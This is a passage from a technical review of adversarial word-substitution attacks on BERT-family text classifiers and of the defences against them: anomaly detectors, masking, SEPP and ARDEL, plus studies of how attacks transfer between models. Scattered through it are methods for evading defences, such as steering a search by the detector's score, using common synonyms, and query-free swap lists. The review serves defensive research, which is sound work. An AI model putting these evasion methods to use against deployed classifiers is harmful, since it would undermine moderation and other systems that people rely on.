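| TextBugger (unseen) | 92.4% / 1.3% | 87.9% / 1.5% | 91.6% / 13.4% |
| Genetic (unseen) | 76.2% / 3.3% | 70.9% / 3.4% | 86.2% / 13.5% |
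| GAN (unseen) | 86.7% / 8.4% | – | 84.2% / 13.4% |

The detector works on attacks it was not trained on, but these closely resemble the training attacks. TextBugger misspells words much as DeepWordBug does, and the genetic attack swaps synonyms much as TextFooler does. Even so, the detector missed nearly three in ten of the genetic attack's IMDB texts. Wang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that attacks of the same type produce similar texts.

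Detectors trained on a single attack can learn to spot misspellings from few examples. The first 100 adversarial examples raised accuracy from 72.7% to 95.0% against DeepWordBug, which misspells words, but only from 67.0% to 74.6% against TextFooler, where accuracy kept improving until about 4,000 examples.

### Attacks that must also pass the detector

Wang, Bao and colleagues then counted an edited text as a successful attack only if it changed BERT's label and the detector scored its degree of anomaly below 0.5. The table shows attack success rates without and with the anomaly condition.

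| Data | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR film reviews | 82.3% → 8.9% | 80.4% → 39.8% | 84.7% → 15.4% |
| SST-2 | 78.6% → 2.3% | 60.9% → 35.9% | 87.3% → 11.7% |
| IMDB | 74.5% → 28.6% | 86.6% → 41.9% | 87.4% → 18.2% |
| MNLI | 76.8% → 33.5% | 86.5% → 45.4% | 89.8% → 20.5% |

The falls are steep, and RoBERTa and another model, ELECTRA, showed the same pattern on MR. Part of the reason is that the detector flags text that passes the attacks' own checks. One edited review said that a director and his team "couldn't have done any best". It was 85.2% similar to the original and the grammar checker found no errors, but the detector gave it a degree of anomaly of 97.6%.

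Wang, Bao and colleagues conclude that these language models are more robust than earlier papers claimed. Like the stricter limits that Morris and colleagues imposed, the test shows that many published successes were clumsy texts. It is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because the detector had been trained on examples from all three attacks. The test also leaves out the genetic attack, which was not in the training data and was the detector's worst case in the previous table.

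The attacks also used the detector only as a filter, running their usual search and discarding any candidate that failed. An attacker who knew the defence could also use the anomaly score to guide the search. They could start from a list of common synonyms that read naturally, or train a similar detector and test attacks against it. Even without any of this, TextFooler succeeded on 36% to 45% of texts.

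The test also left out whole-sentence rewriting by SCPN, because its success rate was already very low under the limit on similarity. But SCPN dates from 2018 and produces phrases that are easy to spot, such as "the movie's easytravel mixture of comedy and romance". A current language model would paraphrase the review fluently, with common words and correct grammar. Its output would lack both the rare synonyms that the frequency check relies on and the oddities that the anomaly detector has learned.

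### Why most alarms are false

The tests above mostly use as many adversarial texts as clean ones. Real traffic is not like that. If a share π of the inputs is adversarial, and the detector has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are right is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose 1% of 10,000 posts are adversarial, and a detector flags 90% of the adversarial posts and 5% of the ordinary ones. It flags 90 of the 100 adversarial posts and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only 90 of its 585 alarms (15.4%) are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

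The next table applies the formula to published rates for three detectors.

| Detector and test | 50% adversarial | 10% adversarial | 1% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency check, IMDB, PWWS | 89% | 48% | 8% |
| Density, IMDB, TextFooler | 91% | 52% | 9% |
| Anomaly detector, IMDB, TextFooler | 96% | 75% | 22% |
| Anomaly detector, MNLI, TextFooler | 87% | 42% | 6% |

The density method's false-alarm rate is higher than the anomaly detector's 1% only because Yoo and colleagues fixed it at 10%. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

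Yoo and colleagues saw the effect in their own data when they stopped balancing adversarial and clean texts. With about one adversarial text to nine clean ones, the density method's F1 score on IMDB fell from 95.0% to 73.7%, although its detection rate was still 98.8%. That F1 score and detection rate imply that about 59% of its alarms were correct. On AG News, where the strict attack succeeded on only about 5% of texts, F1 was 47.4%, which implies that about 31% of alarms were correct.

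False alarms probably affect some writers more than others. A check for rare words or odd phrasing is more likely to flag technical vocabulary, dialect and the writing of people still learning English.

Counting alarms per account may help, because a search like TextFooler's sends hundreds of related texts. An ordinary user who sends 20 posts, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, sets off five or more alarms only about once in 400 times. But early candidates in a search differ from the original by only a word, and Yoo and colleagues found that detection became much worse when they included failed attempts by the subtler attacks. False alarms also tend to cluster in the accounts of particular users, because people keep their writing style. Counting would also miss a transfer attack, which needs only one submission.

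### Rejecting the text or repairing it

The harm from a false alarm depends on what is done with flagged texts. Yoo and colleagues favour discarding them when the aim is to learn about a population, such as a product's customers. An adversarial review carries no information about real customers, even if the classifier labels it correctly, and losing 5% of genuine reviews does little harm if the losses don't depend on the opinions expressed. In moderation, rejecting flagged posts would block 495 legitimate posts to stop 90 adversarial ones, while sending them to reviewers would create 585 cases. Rejection also lets attackers learn whether a candidate passed, which helps them with the next attempt.

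False alarms do less harm when flagged texts are repaired, because the texts still get a label. Wang, Bao and colleagues run a spelling checker on flagged texts, then apply the random synonym swaps described earlier. They train the classifier on texts altered in the same way. On SST-2, altering every text lowered clean accuracy from 92.6% to 91.8% and raised accuracy on finished adversarial texts, averaged over four attacks, from 34.9% to 61.7%. At those rates, repairing the 585 flagged posts would lose about 4 correct labels among the false alarms and gain about 24 among the real attacks. The loss may be larger, because clean texts that get flagged are unusual.

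Leaving unflagged texts unaltered helps more when alteration does more harm to accuracy. On MR, the full defence kept 86.4% clean accuracy, compared with 79.0% for SAFER, which alters every text. Under TextFooler, the full defence scored 66.2% and SAFER 55.4%. On SST-2, SAFER did slightly better under attack, with 75.1% compared with 72.3%.

### Defensive Dual Masking

*Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repairs every text without first checking whether it is adversarial. During fine-tuning, the method inserts a row of BERT's mask tokens at the start of each training text, equal to 20% of the text's length. At test time, it ranks the input's word pieces by how rarely they occur in the training data, as the frequency check does, and replaces the rarest 20% with masks. BERT then classifies the text once, without predicting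 the masked words.

Their theory treats the text's summary vector as a random point on the line between the unchanged words and the substituted word. Under that assumption, if the substitute is far enough from the other words, masking it brings the summary closer on average to that of the original text. Real attention weights are not random in this way, so the theorem helps explain why masking can work but does not guarantee that it will.

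Clean accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of plain BERT on all four datasets. Under TextFooler, accuracy rose from 4.6% to 63.3% on SST-2, from 19.1% to 82.3% on AG News, from 10.3% to 76.3% on IMDB and from 6.5% to 55.2% on MR. Averaged over four attacks, the method beat every competitor in the paper's comparison on each dataset. However, most of the competitors' scores came from their original papers, which can set different limits on the attacker. The comparison also omits DiffuseDef, whose reported accuracy under TextFooler was about 2 points higher on AG News and 6 points higher on IMDB.

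The same base-rate problem arises within a single text. TextFooler had altered only about 7% of the word pieces in the IMDB reviews, so with a masking budget of 20%, most of the masks had to cover unaltered pieces. The method hid 88.8% of the altered pieces, but these made up only 31% of everything it masked. On AG News, where the attack had altered about 18% of the pieces, that share was 81%.

Yang and colleagues found that missing an altered word usually did more damage than masking an unaltered one. When they replaced the frequency ranking with a 2023 detector that uses a masked language model to find suspicious words, accuracy under TextFooler rose to 88.7% on AG News and 86.5% on IMDB. An attacker who knows the frequency rule could also evade it by swapping in common synonyms, or use up the limited number of masks by adding a few rare but harmless words.

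### Handing the decision to other members

An ensemble can also replace a prediction that it flags as wrong. Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021), in *SEPP*, run five classifiers on each text: a convolutional network, a recurrent network and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. For the classifier under attack, the program computes the gap between its confidence in its chosen label and each other classifier's confidence in that label, and counts how many of the others choose a different label. A small neural network, trained on correctly and wrongly classified texts, uses these numbers to decide whether the prediction is wrong. If it is, the average of the other four classifiers' predictions replaces it. Another network predicts which classifier the attacker is targeting.

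In one example, someone edits a negative film review until the convolutional network gives "positive" a probability of 68%. The other four models give it 11%, 22%, 23% and 33%, which is 35 to 57 points lower, so all four disagree with the network. The average of those four is 22%, which returns the label to negative.

Under PWWS attacks on the convolutional network, accuracy on IMDB was 22.9% for that network alone and 94.0% with SEPP. An ordinary ensemble of the same five models already reached 92.6%, so the alarm added little. False alarms do little harm here because the replacements are mostly better than the model they replace. On clean reviews, RoBERTa alone scored about 96.5% and SEPP scored 96.6%. Taking the decision away from the wrong member could reduce accuracy more in an ensemble like ARDEL, which has its own one-class detector, because its members are more evenly matched.

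The attacker in these tests tried to fool only the convolutional network, so the other four models were never attacked directly. SEPP's correction depends on those four models answering correctly, and its alarm depends on their disagreeing with the convolutional network. A text that fooled all five would produce only small gaps, so it would not trigger the alarm.

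## ARDEL: weighting BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT by input

SEPP uses one classifier until it detects a mistake. ARDEL, presented in Waghela, Sen and Rakshit's *Adversarial Robustness through Dynamic Ensemble Learning* (2024), instead combines the predictions of all its models and recalculates their weights for each text. It also uses adversarial training, random noise, masking and a detector. The paper reports accuracy under attack above 80% on both AG News and IMDB, but gaps in its description make it hard to tell which part of the system produces this result.

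### The path of a text through the ensemble

Waghela and colleagues first fine-tune the base-size versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on the task. They then run TextFooler on the training texts, add the edited versions to the training set with the correct labels, and train the three models again. They also add dropout to the models.

They list the program's functions without saying exactly how these connect. The most natural order for a new text is this:

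1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.03 to the input.
2. Mask parts of the input, each with a probability between 0.05 and 0.3.
3. Ask the detector whether the text's features look normal.
4. Ask the weighting model for one weight per member, based on the text's features.
5. Adjust the weights according to the detector's answer.
6. Multiply each member's output by its weight, add up the results and return the label with the highest total.

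The weighting model is a random forest. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input's features, such as whether the third one exceeds 0.2, and predicts the average target value of the training examples with the same test results. A forest grows many such trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. If the target weights are positive and add up to 1, the predicted weights also have these properties, because averaging preserves them. But a forest has no gradient, so the members and the weighting model can't be trained together as SHIELD's heads and weights are.

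Suppose an attacker has edited a scathing film review, and the confidence in "negative" is now 10% for BERT, 70% for RoBERTa and 60% for ALBERT. With equal weights the average is 46.7%, so the ensemble labels the review "positive". With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 the average is 55%, and the ensemble labels it correctly. The weighting model has to predict from the text alone that BERT is the least reliable member for this review.

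The detector is a one-class support vector machine, which learns from ordinary texts only. It draws a boundary around the region of feature space where most of them lie, then returns 1 for a text inside and −1 for one outside. A constant ν sets roughly what share of the training texts may fall outside. In scikit-learn, the library that ARDEL uses, the default is 0.5, which would flag about half of all ordinary texts. Waghela and colleagues don't report their value of ν, a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

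ARDEL is described as lowering the weights of members susceptible to the detected attack pattern, but a detector that returns only 1 or −1 can't identify that pattern. It might detect that something is wrong with a text, but not whether the problem is a misspelling or a rare synonym, and the best member to use could depend on which it is. There is also no formula for how a −1 changes the weights.

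### What the description leaves open

The biggest gap is that Waghela and colleagues do not list the features the weighting model uses. They call them "input features" and mention only characteristics of the text and the performance of the models. The choice of features affects how an attacker could get around the weighting. If they are surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, an attacker can avoid changing them by using common synonyms. If they are BERT's vectors for the text, an edit that misleads BERT may also shift the weights. If they are the members' confidence values, the forest may learn to give the most weight to the most confident member, and an adversarial text can make a member confidently wrong.

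The training targets are missing too. The regression forest has to be trained on a set of ideal weights for each text. One obvious choice would be each model's confidence in the correct label, scaled so that the three weights add up to 1.

The order of the steps raises a related problem. Waghela and colleagues train the weighting model in their third step, generate adversarial texts in the eighth and retrain the members in the ninth. If the program runs in that order, the weighting model learns from clean texts, which nearly every member classifies correctly, before adversarial training changes the members. Chai and colleagues, who list ARDEL among the earlier ensemble methods, argue that in such methods generally, weights learned without attacks may favour the less robust members.

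The paper describes the masking function in two incompatible ways. It first says that the function uses gradients to find and mask the words that an attacker has probably changed. It then describes masking random parts of the input, with a probability for each element as the only setting. A possible explanation is that ARDEL follows RSMI, in which Moon and colleagues sometimes choose at random among the words with the largest gradients. But RSMI masks two to four words, whereas a probability of 0.05 to 0.3 for each word piece would hide between 3 and 15 pieces of an average AG News item, and between 16 and 94 of an average IMDB review. Whether the masking is guided by gradients or purely random matters because Moon and colleagues found that purely random masking mostly hides a model's weaknesses from the attacker's search.

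It is also unclear where ARDEL adds its noise. RSMI adds noise to the outputs of several hidden layers because, as Moon and colleagues explain, a sequence of words is discrete and cannot take a small numerical disturbance. ARDEL's function adds noise to the "input data tensor". A language model's raw input is a list of whole numbers that stand for word pieces, and adding 0.02 to such a number is meaningless, so ARDEL must disturb the word vectors or some later layer. The number of noisy copies is also missing, although the method is supposed to average over them.

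The two accounts of the adversarial training also differ. In the design, the training examples come from TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, but the implementation uses only TextFooler. The evaluation uses all three attacks, so two of them would have been new to the members if they had trained only on TextFooler, and none would have been new if they had trained on all three.

### The members, and the missing T5

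The abstract lists GPT, BERT, RoBERTa and T5 as models that need protection, but the ensemble in the experiments contains neither GPT nor T5. Its three members, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, are less varied than that list. BERT and ALBERT were trained on the same Wikipedia articles and books, which are also part of RoBERTa's larger training set. All three were trained mainly to fill in hidden words.

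T5 would differ more. It is a Google model that reads a text with one network and writes its answer with another, so even a label comes out as a word. To include it in a weighted sum, an engineer would turn the probabilities of the possible label words into confidence values. Some evidence suggests that it would be a useful member. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) compares several search methods for word-level attacks on models that classify Yelp reviews. The attacks succeeded against T5 69% to 76% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for DistilBERT, DeBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The attacks on T5 also needed more queries. Each attack targeted a single model, however, so the results don't show whether a text that fools BERT also fools T5. Moon and colleagues also applied RSMI to a large T5 by itself. No published text defence appears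 to use T5 in an ensemble.

### The ceiling on weighting

A weighted average can't rescue a two-label decision that every member gets wrong. Let pⱼ be member j's confidence in the correct label, and let the weights wⱼ be positive or zero and add up to 1. If every member is wrong, every pⱼ is below 0.5, and

Σ wⱼ pⱼ ≤ max pⱼ < 0.5

so the ensemble is wrong whatever the weights. The same holds for logits, because a sum of negative margins with positive weights is negative. In the film review example, if the attacker also pushes RoBERTa and ALBERT below 50%, the best possible weighting model can only choose among wrong answers.

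With more than two labels, a weighted average can be right even when every member is wrong. Suppose three members each give "sports", the correct label of a news item, a confidence of 0.4, and each gives 0.5 to a different wrong label. With equal weights, "sports" averages 0.4 and each wrong label only 0.2. But if all the members rate "world news" above "sports", "world news" also scores higher in every weighted average.

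Researchers who study classifier selection call this upper limit on accuracy the Oracle. *META-DES.Oracle* (2018) defines it as an imaginary selector that always picks a member with the right answer if there is one. With two labels, the best possible weighting model is exactly as accurate as the Oracle, since it can put all the weight on one correct member. The paper also treats choosing members as a second classification problem with its own training data, which is essentially what ARDEL's forest does with weights.

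The ceiling can be far above what a real selector achieves. *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* gives an example with five simple linear classifiers on a two-class problem.

In that 2015 analysis, the best of the five is right 53.5% of the time and the others about half the time, while the Oracle reaches 99.5%. Part of the Oracle's score is luck, since five coin tosses would include at least one correct answer 96.9% of the time. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017), a study of guessing a writer's first language, warns that lucky guesses exaggerate the Oracle's score. According to *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* (2018), selection methods can also fail to pick a correct member even when the pool is certain to contain one.

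ARDEL's tables allow a rough estimate of the highest accuracy that weighting by input could reach on attacked text. Under TextFooler on IMDB, the accuracy of FreeLB++ is 44.2% with BERT, 46.0% with RoBERTa and 45.6% with ALBERT. If three such members made independent errors on one set of attacked reviews, all three would be wrong on 16.4% of them, so perfect weights would give 83.6% accuracy, while a majority vote would give only 42.9%. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, perfect weights would give 46.0%, the same as RoBERTa alone. The three rates come from separate attacks on each member, and a single text would probably fool all three less often. The ceiling depends on how often all members fail together, which Waghela and colleagues do not report.

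### Results on AG News and IMDB

The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent, as Waghela and colleagues report it.

| Defence | AG News, BERT | AG News, RoBERTa | AG News, ALBERT | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, RoBERTa | IMDB, ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 7.7 | 21.3 | 18.8 |
| InfoBERT | 35.5 | 40.2 | 37.4 | 29.2 | 30.9 | 30.1 |
| FreeLB++ | 54.7 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 45.6 |
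| RSMI | 52.6 | 64.2 | 60.3 | 60.0 | 77.9 | 72.5 |
| ARDEL | 82.7 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 83.4 | 83.1 |

With BERT on AG News, ARDEL is 28 points ahead of FreeLB++, the next best method in that column. With RoBERTa on IMDB, its lead over RSMI is only 5.5 points. Under BERT-Attack and TextBugger, ARDEL's accuracy ranges from 82.8% to 86.4%. The results cover only these three attacks, without the tests of changed sentence structure promised in the introduction.

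Clean accuracy on IMDB is 93.8% with BERT, 94.7% with RoBERTa and 94.1% with ALBERT, slightly above the undefended models and slightly below FreeLB++. On AG News it rises from 94.4% to 96.8% with BERT and reaches 97.1% with the other two. These gains are surprising because noise and masks usually lower clean accuracy slightly, as they do for RSMI in the same table. An ensemble of three models might offset this loss, but a 2.4-point gain removes more than 40% of BERT's errors, and no other defence in the comparison exceeds 95.5%.

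The average number of queries rises too. The next table shows it for BERT.

| Defence | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | AG News, TextBugger | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 348 | 379 | 372 | 540 | 378 | 534 |
| FreeLB++ | 426 | 390 | 430 | 784 | 426 | 829 |
| RSMI | 680 | 687 | 737 | 2,840 | 2,070 | 3,455 |
| ARDEL | 835 | 922 | 1,120 | 3,486 | 3,120 | 4,380 |

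With RoBERTa and ALBERT, ARDEL's counts range from 894 to 1,028 on AG News and from 3,179 to 4,684 on IMDB. RSMI already produces most of the increase over an undefended BERT, so noise and masks probably account for much of it. If the averages include failed attacks, which try every candidate, higher accuracy alone also raises the count.

Waghela and colleagues do not report running times. ARDEL's three members need at least three passes through networks of BERT's size, since ALBERT's shared weights save memory but not computation. If each member needed the 92 billion operations that Li, Zhou and colleagues calculate for RSMI, one text would take about 276 billion, not counting any voting over copies.

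### What "ARDEL with BERT" could mean

The tables list separate ARDEL results for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, although the ensemble contains all three. Waghela and colleagues do not explain why, and each possible interpretation has a problem.

The three rows seem to describe three different systems, since the ensemble's clean accuracy on IMDB varies between 93.8% and 94.7%. If the attacker had searched for texts that fool BERT alone and then submitted them to the whole ensemble, clean accuracy would be the same in all three rows, because clean texts involve no attacker.

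Each system might instead consist of several copies of one model, perhaps with different noise. This fits the ablations, which use only BERT and have a row called "RSMI + Ensemble". It also fits the clean scores on IMDB, which rank in the same order as those of the undefended models. But if each system is built this way, the results would not test the combination of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the central idea of the method.

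Or the named model might have a special role in a mixed ensemble, such as supplying the features for the weighting model. That would keep the design intact, but the description includes no such role. Without the code or a clarification, a reader can't tell how many different models produced the 82.7%.

### Where the comparison figures come from

For BERT and RoBERTa, Waghela and colleagues list 112 figures for the undefended model, InfoBERT, FreeLB++ and RSMI. These cover clean accuracy, accuracy under three attacks and three query counts on each dataset. All but one are identical to those in the first version of the DiffuseDef paper by Li, Zhou and colleagues, which came out five months earlier. The exception is FreeLB++ with RoBERTa under BERT-Attack on IMDB, which is 33.9% in the earlier paper and 43.9% in the later one. Fresh experiments averaged over five random seeds would be very unlikely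 to agree to the last digit, so these rows almost certainly come from the DiffuseDef paper. That paper has no corresponding rows for ALBERT.

Reusing published figures is normal, but the comparison is fair only if the data, test samples and limits on the attacker are the same. Li, Zhou and colleagues used the limits of the 2021 benchmark. Waghela and colleagues state that they used those of the BERT-Attack paper, which would be a different test. This may be a slip, since the benchmark and the BERT-Attack paper both have a first author called Li, and Waghela and colleagues also list the benchmark in their references.

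The ARDEL paper also cites DiffuseDef as related work but leaves DiffuseDef's results out of its tables. The two papers share 12 combinations of dataset, model and attack, and DiffuseDef on FreeLB++ scores higher in ten of them. On AG News with BERT under TextFooler, it scores 84.5% to ARDEL's 82.7%. ARDEL's largest lead is on IMDB with BERT under TextFooler, where it scores 84.8% to DiffuseDef's 82.1%. All the differences are below three points, so one classifier with a denoiser does about as well as the weighted ensemble.

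### The ablations on QNLI and MNLI

Waghela and colleagues ran their ablations on two sentence-pair tasks, with BERT only. The figures are percentages.

| Version | QNLI clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger | MNLI clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90.8 | 21.5 | 31.2 | 28.7 | 84.1 | 25.3 | 37.8 | 32.4 |
| RSMI | 87.4 | 35.2 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 82.1 | 31.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
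| RSMI + Ensemble | 86.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 67.2 | 83.4 | 60.8 | 67.2 | 65.2 |

Under TextFooler, the average number of queries rose from 195 to 317, then 489 on QNLI, and from 347 to 519, then 792 on MNLI. RSMI alone adds only 1 to 6 points on MNLI, and the ensemble in the last row adds about 28 to 30 more.

The table can't separate the effects of ARDEL's components, because going from the second row to the third may add the other members, the weighting model, the detector and the adversarial training all at once. Waghela and colleagues would have to compare the forest's weights with equal weights for the same members to isolate the weighting model, and run the system with and without step 5 to isolate the detector. They made neither comparison, so the paper gives no separate evidence for dynamic weighting, which the method is named after.

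On clean QNLI text, the ensemble is a point less accurate than RSMI with BERT alone. One would expect the opposite if RoBERTa were a member, since Li, Zhou and colleagues measured 89.3% clean accuracy for RSMI with RoBERTa on the same task and 87.4% with BERT. This again suggests that the ensemble in the ablation may consist of copies of BERT.

All the attacks in the experiments are standard recipes from a public library. None of them is designed to find a text on which all the members fail, keep the detector's output at 1, push the weight towards a member that the attacker has already fooled, or repeat queries to average out the noise. Because the weights depend on the text, an attacker who edits the text can also change the weights, and a weighting model trained only on clean texts has not been trained to resist this.

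## Adversarial texts that fool many models at once

Although nobody has reported how often a single text defeats every member of ARDEL, researchers have measured something close to it for many other models, by taking texts that fool one model and giving them to another. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define the fooling rate as

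FR = Q / P

P is the number of adversarial inputs that fool the source model, which the attacker worked on, and Q is the number of those that also fool the target model. A high ratio of Q to P means that the two models share most of the weaknesses the attack found. It also helps attackers. Li, Ji and colleagues point out in the TextBugger paper that transfer lets them attack an online service that limits the number of queries.

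### Sixty-three classifiers compared in pairs

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, trained 63 classifiers on AG News and again on MR, a collection of film reviews. Sixty were older designs: LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read text in order; two-way LSTMs, which also read it backwards; and convolutional networks, with between one and six layers. Each came in six input forms. Four used whole words and differed only in their starting word vectors, which were either random or from one of three published sets. The fifth used single characters, and the sixth used ELMo, a pretrained model that draws on both words and characters. The other three were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

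They attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset with PWWS, the greedy synonym search, and with the genetic attack. Both attacks could use only WordNet synonyms with the same part of speech. For each model, they randomly chose 500 of the texts that had fooled it and gave them to the other models.

To find out which design choices matter, the researchers changed one at a time. To measure the effect of architecture on a two-layer LSTM that reads words, for example, they tested it on adversarial texts made on a two-layer convolutional network that also reads words. Some models are easily fooled by texts made on any model, so raw success rates would be misleading. The researchers therefore trained each model twice from different random starting weights, measured how often texts made on one copy fooled its twin, and compared every other rate with that. For example, if texts from a third model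 fool A 70% of the time and B 50%, but A's twin rate is 90% and B's is 60%, then B has more in common with the third model, because its rate is only 10 points below its twin rate, while A's is 20 points below.

The table gives these gaps in percentage points. A larger gap means that the two models share fewer failures.

| What differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic | MR, PWWS | MR, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
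| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation, the way a model splits text into units, comes first in every column, and the rest of the order is also the same throughout. But the gaps under the genetic attack are only about a tenth to a quarter of those under PWWS. Texts from the genetic attack, which searches more thoroughly, may pass between tokenisers almost as easily as between twins, or they may transfer poorly even between twins. The gaps alone can't show which explanation is right. If it is the first, varied tokenisers offer little protection against an attacker who searches thoroughly.

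One of their examples suggests why tokenisation matters. They took a news item that begins "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings update" and measured how far eight substitutes for "Storage" lowered each model's score for the correct label. In a typical word-based model, five of the eight, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", changed the score by exactly the same amount. These words were probably missing from the models' dictionaries, so the models treated them all as "unknown", as they do with misspellings. A rare synonym then affects every word-based model in much the same way, but not models that read word pieces or characters.

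### Choosing members that fail on different texts

The next table gives the unadjusted rates on AG News under PWWS, in per cent. Each figure is an average over all pairs of models of the two kinds.

| Texts made on | Fool LSTM | Fool two-way LSTM | Fool convolutional | Fool BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 19.0 |
| Two-way LSTM | 38.7 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| Convolutional | 34.3 | 33.4 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
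| BERT family | 35.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 39.6 |

Adversarial texts made on one model in the BERT family fool another model in the family 39.6% of the time, compared with 19.0% for texts made on LSTMs. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT therefore count as one kind of model in an ensemble. Yuan and colleagues think the family resists texts made on other kinds of model because it is pretrained, uses word pieces and relies on more of the words in a text than smaller models, which depend on a few keywords.

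Mixing tokenisers in an ensemble helps against some attacks. Texts made on word-based models fool character-based ones only about 22% of the time. But transfer is not symmetric, and an attacker facing an ensemble that contains BERT can choose to make texts on BERT. Texts that fool one BERT-family model also fool the LSTMs 35.7% of the time, the convolutional networks 34.8% and the character-based models 32.8%. The rate for the character-based models, the most different in the study, is about seven percentage points lower than for a second BERT-family model.

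In a vote of three, that is a small gain. Suppose the attacker has already fooled BERT, and the other two members fail independently at the rates above. The correct label gets at most one vote in 63.5% of cases if the others are RoBERTa and ALBERT, and in 58.1% if they are an LSTM and a convolutional network. The smaller networks are also much easier to fool directly. Pairing BERT with an LSTM helps the LSTM far more than it helps BERT. A BERT-sized model that takes characters as input might combine the two advantages, but the 63 models did not include one.

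Sharing a pretrained component seems to make models more vulnerable to the same adversarial texts than sharing an architecture does. Texts made to fool one ELMo-based model also fooled another 67.9% of the time, the highest rate for any input form, even though these models included both recurrent and convolutional networks. The rate was 45.7% for word-based models that started from random vectors.

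### The 84.9% and 90.2% in the TextFooler paper

Chai and colleagues cite much stronger transfer as one reason existing ensembles fall short. According to their review, texts that TextFooler made to fool a convolutional network also had success rates of 84.9% against an LSTM and 90.2% against BERT. Both rates are more than double any rate between different architectures in the 63-model study.

In the TextFooler paper, Jin and colleagues report a table of "the accuracy of adversaries generated for model i evaluated on model j", so it is a misreading to treat those numbers as the rates at which the texts fooled the models. The LSTM still correctly labelled 84.9% of the texts generated for another model, and BERT 90.2%, so the texts fooled them only 15.1% and 9.8% of the time.

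The surrounding numbers support the caption's description of 90.2% as an accuracy. BERT's accuracy on unedited IMDB reviews was 90.9%, so the transferred texts hardly affected it. If 90.2% were a success rate, texts made without any access to BERT would have beaten TextFooler's direct attack on BERT, which succeeded 85.0% of the time. Jin and colleagues also remark that transfer was higher between models that judge sentence pairs, and the figures there are lower, between 49.4 and 67.7, as they should be if they are accuracies. They also write that texts made on BERT transfer best, which on IMDB is true only if the figures are success rates, but this is probably an error in the prose.

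Later papers present transfer in the same way. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) has a similar table, with a note that lower scores mean better transfer. An LSTM correctly labelled 52.5% of the Yelp reviews made against BERT, so 47.5% fooled it. In the BERT-Attack paper, Li, Ma and colleagues also measured accuracy, and their IMDB texts fooled a second model 13% to 29% of the time. On MNLI, 57% of the texts made against base-size BERT fooled the large model, and 55% of those made against the large model fooled the base-size one.

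The MNLI rates probably overstate the shared weakness, because some of BERT-Attack's edits there changed the right answer. Good models will all give the new answer in those cases and be counted as fooled.

Chai and colleagues' worry is still reasonable, but the evidence they cite counts against it, because texts aimed at one small network had almost no effect on BERT. Attacks aimed at several models at once provide better evidence for their worry.

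### A few models that stand in for the rest

Yuan and colleagues averaged the logits of a small group of models, ran the attack on that average and tested the results on models outside the group. To choose the group they scored each candidate set S by

f(S) = average over targets t of [ max over s in S of ( min over attacks a of r(s, t, a) ) ]

Here r(s, t, a) is the share of texts made on model s with attack a that fool model t, and a model never counts as its own source. A set scores well if, for every target, at least one model in the set produces texts that fool that target under both attacks. For example, if the set is an LSTM and RoBERTa and the target is ALBERT, the averages above are about 19% for the LSTM and 40% for RoBERTa, so the set scores about 40% for that target.

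A genetic algorithm then searched for the best set of models. It merged pairs of high-scoring sets, drew a new set at random from the merged list and sometimes replaced one model. For comparison, a senior researcher built sets by hand, starting with the model whose texts transferred best and adding models that differed from it. The algorithm's sets usually did better, especially the small ones, and adding models beyond six helped little. In some cases, texts made on a set fooled another model more often than texts made on that model's twin.

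For AG News under PWWS, the best set of four models was an LSTM with ELMo, a word-level bidirectional LSTM, a word-level convolutional network and RoBERTa. On both datasets, the search picked RoBERTa but never BERT or ALBERT. An attacker seems to need just one model from the BERT family, although the family made up only three of the 63 models and so had little influence on the score.

### Word swaps that work without any queries

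The researchers then turned the group's weaknesses into a list of word swaps. Their program goes through the training texts and tries every permitted substitute for every word. For each swap, it adds up how far the group's logit for the correct label falls and how far the logits for the wrong labels rise, then averages this over all the texts in which the swap was possible. To attack a new text, it applies the highest-scoring swaps first, changing up to 30% of the words, without querying the target model.

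They also built a cruder list without using any model. It favours swaps that replace a word with one less associated with the correct label and more associated with a wrong one. The association is measured by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Queries per text | AG News, all 63 | AG News, BERT | MR, all 63 | MR, BERT |
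|---|---|---|---|---|---|
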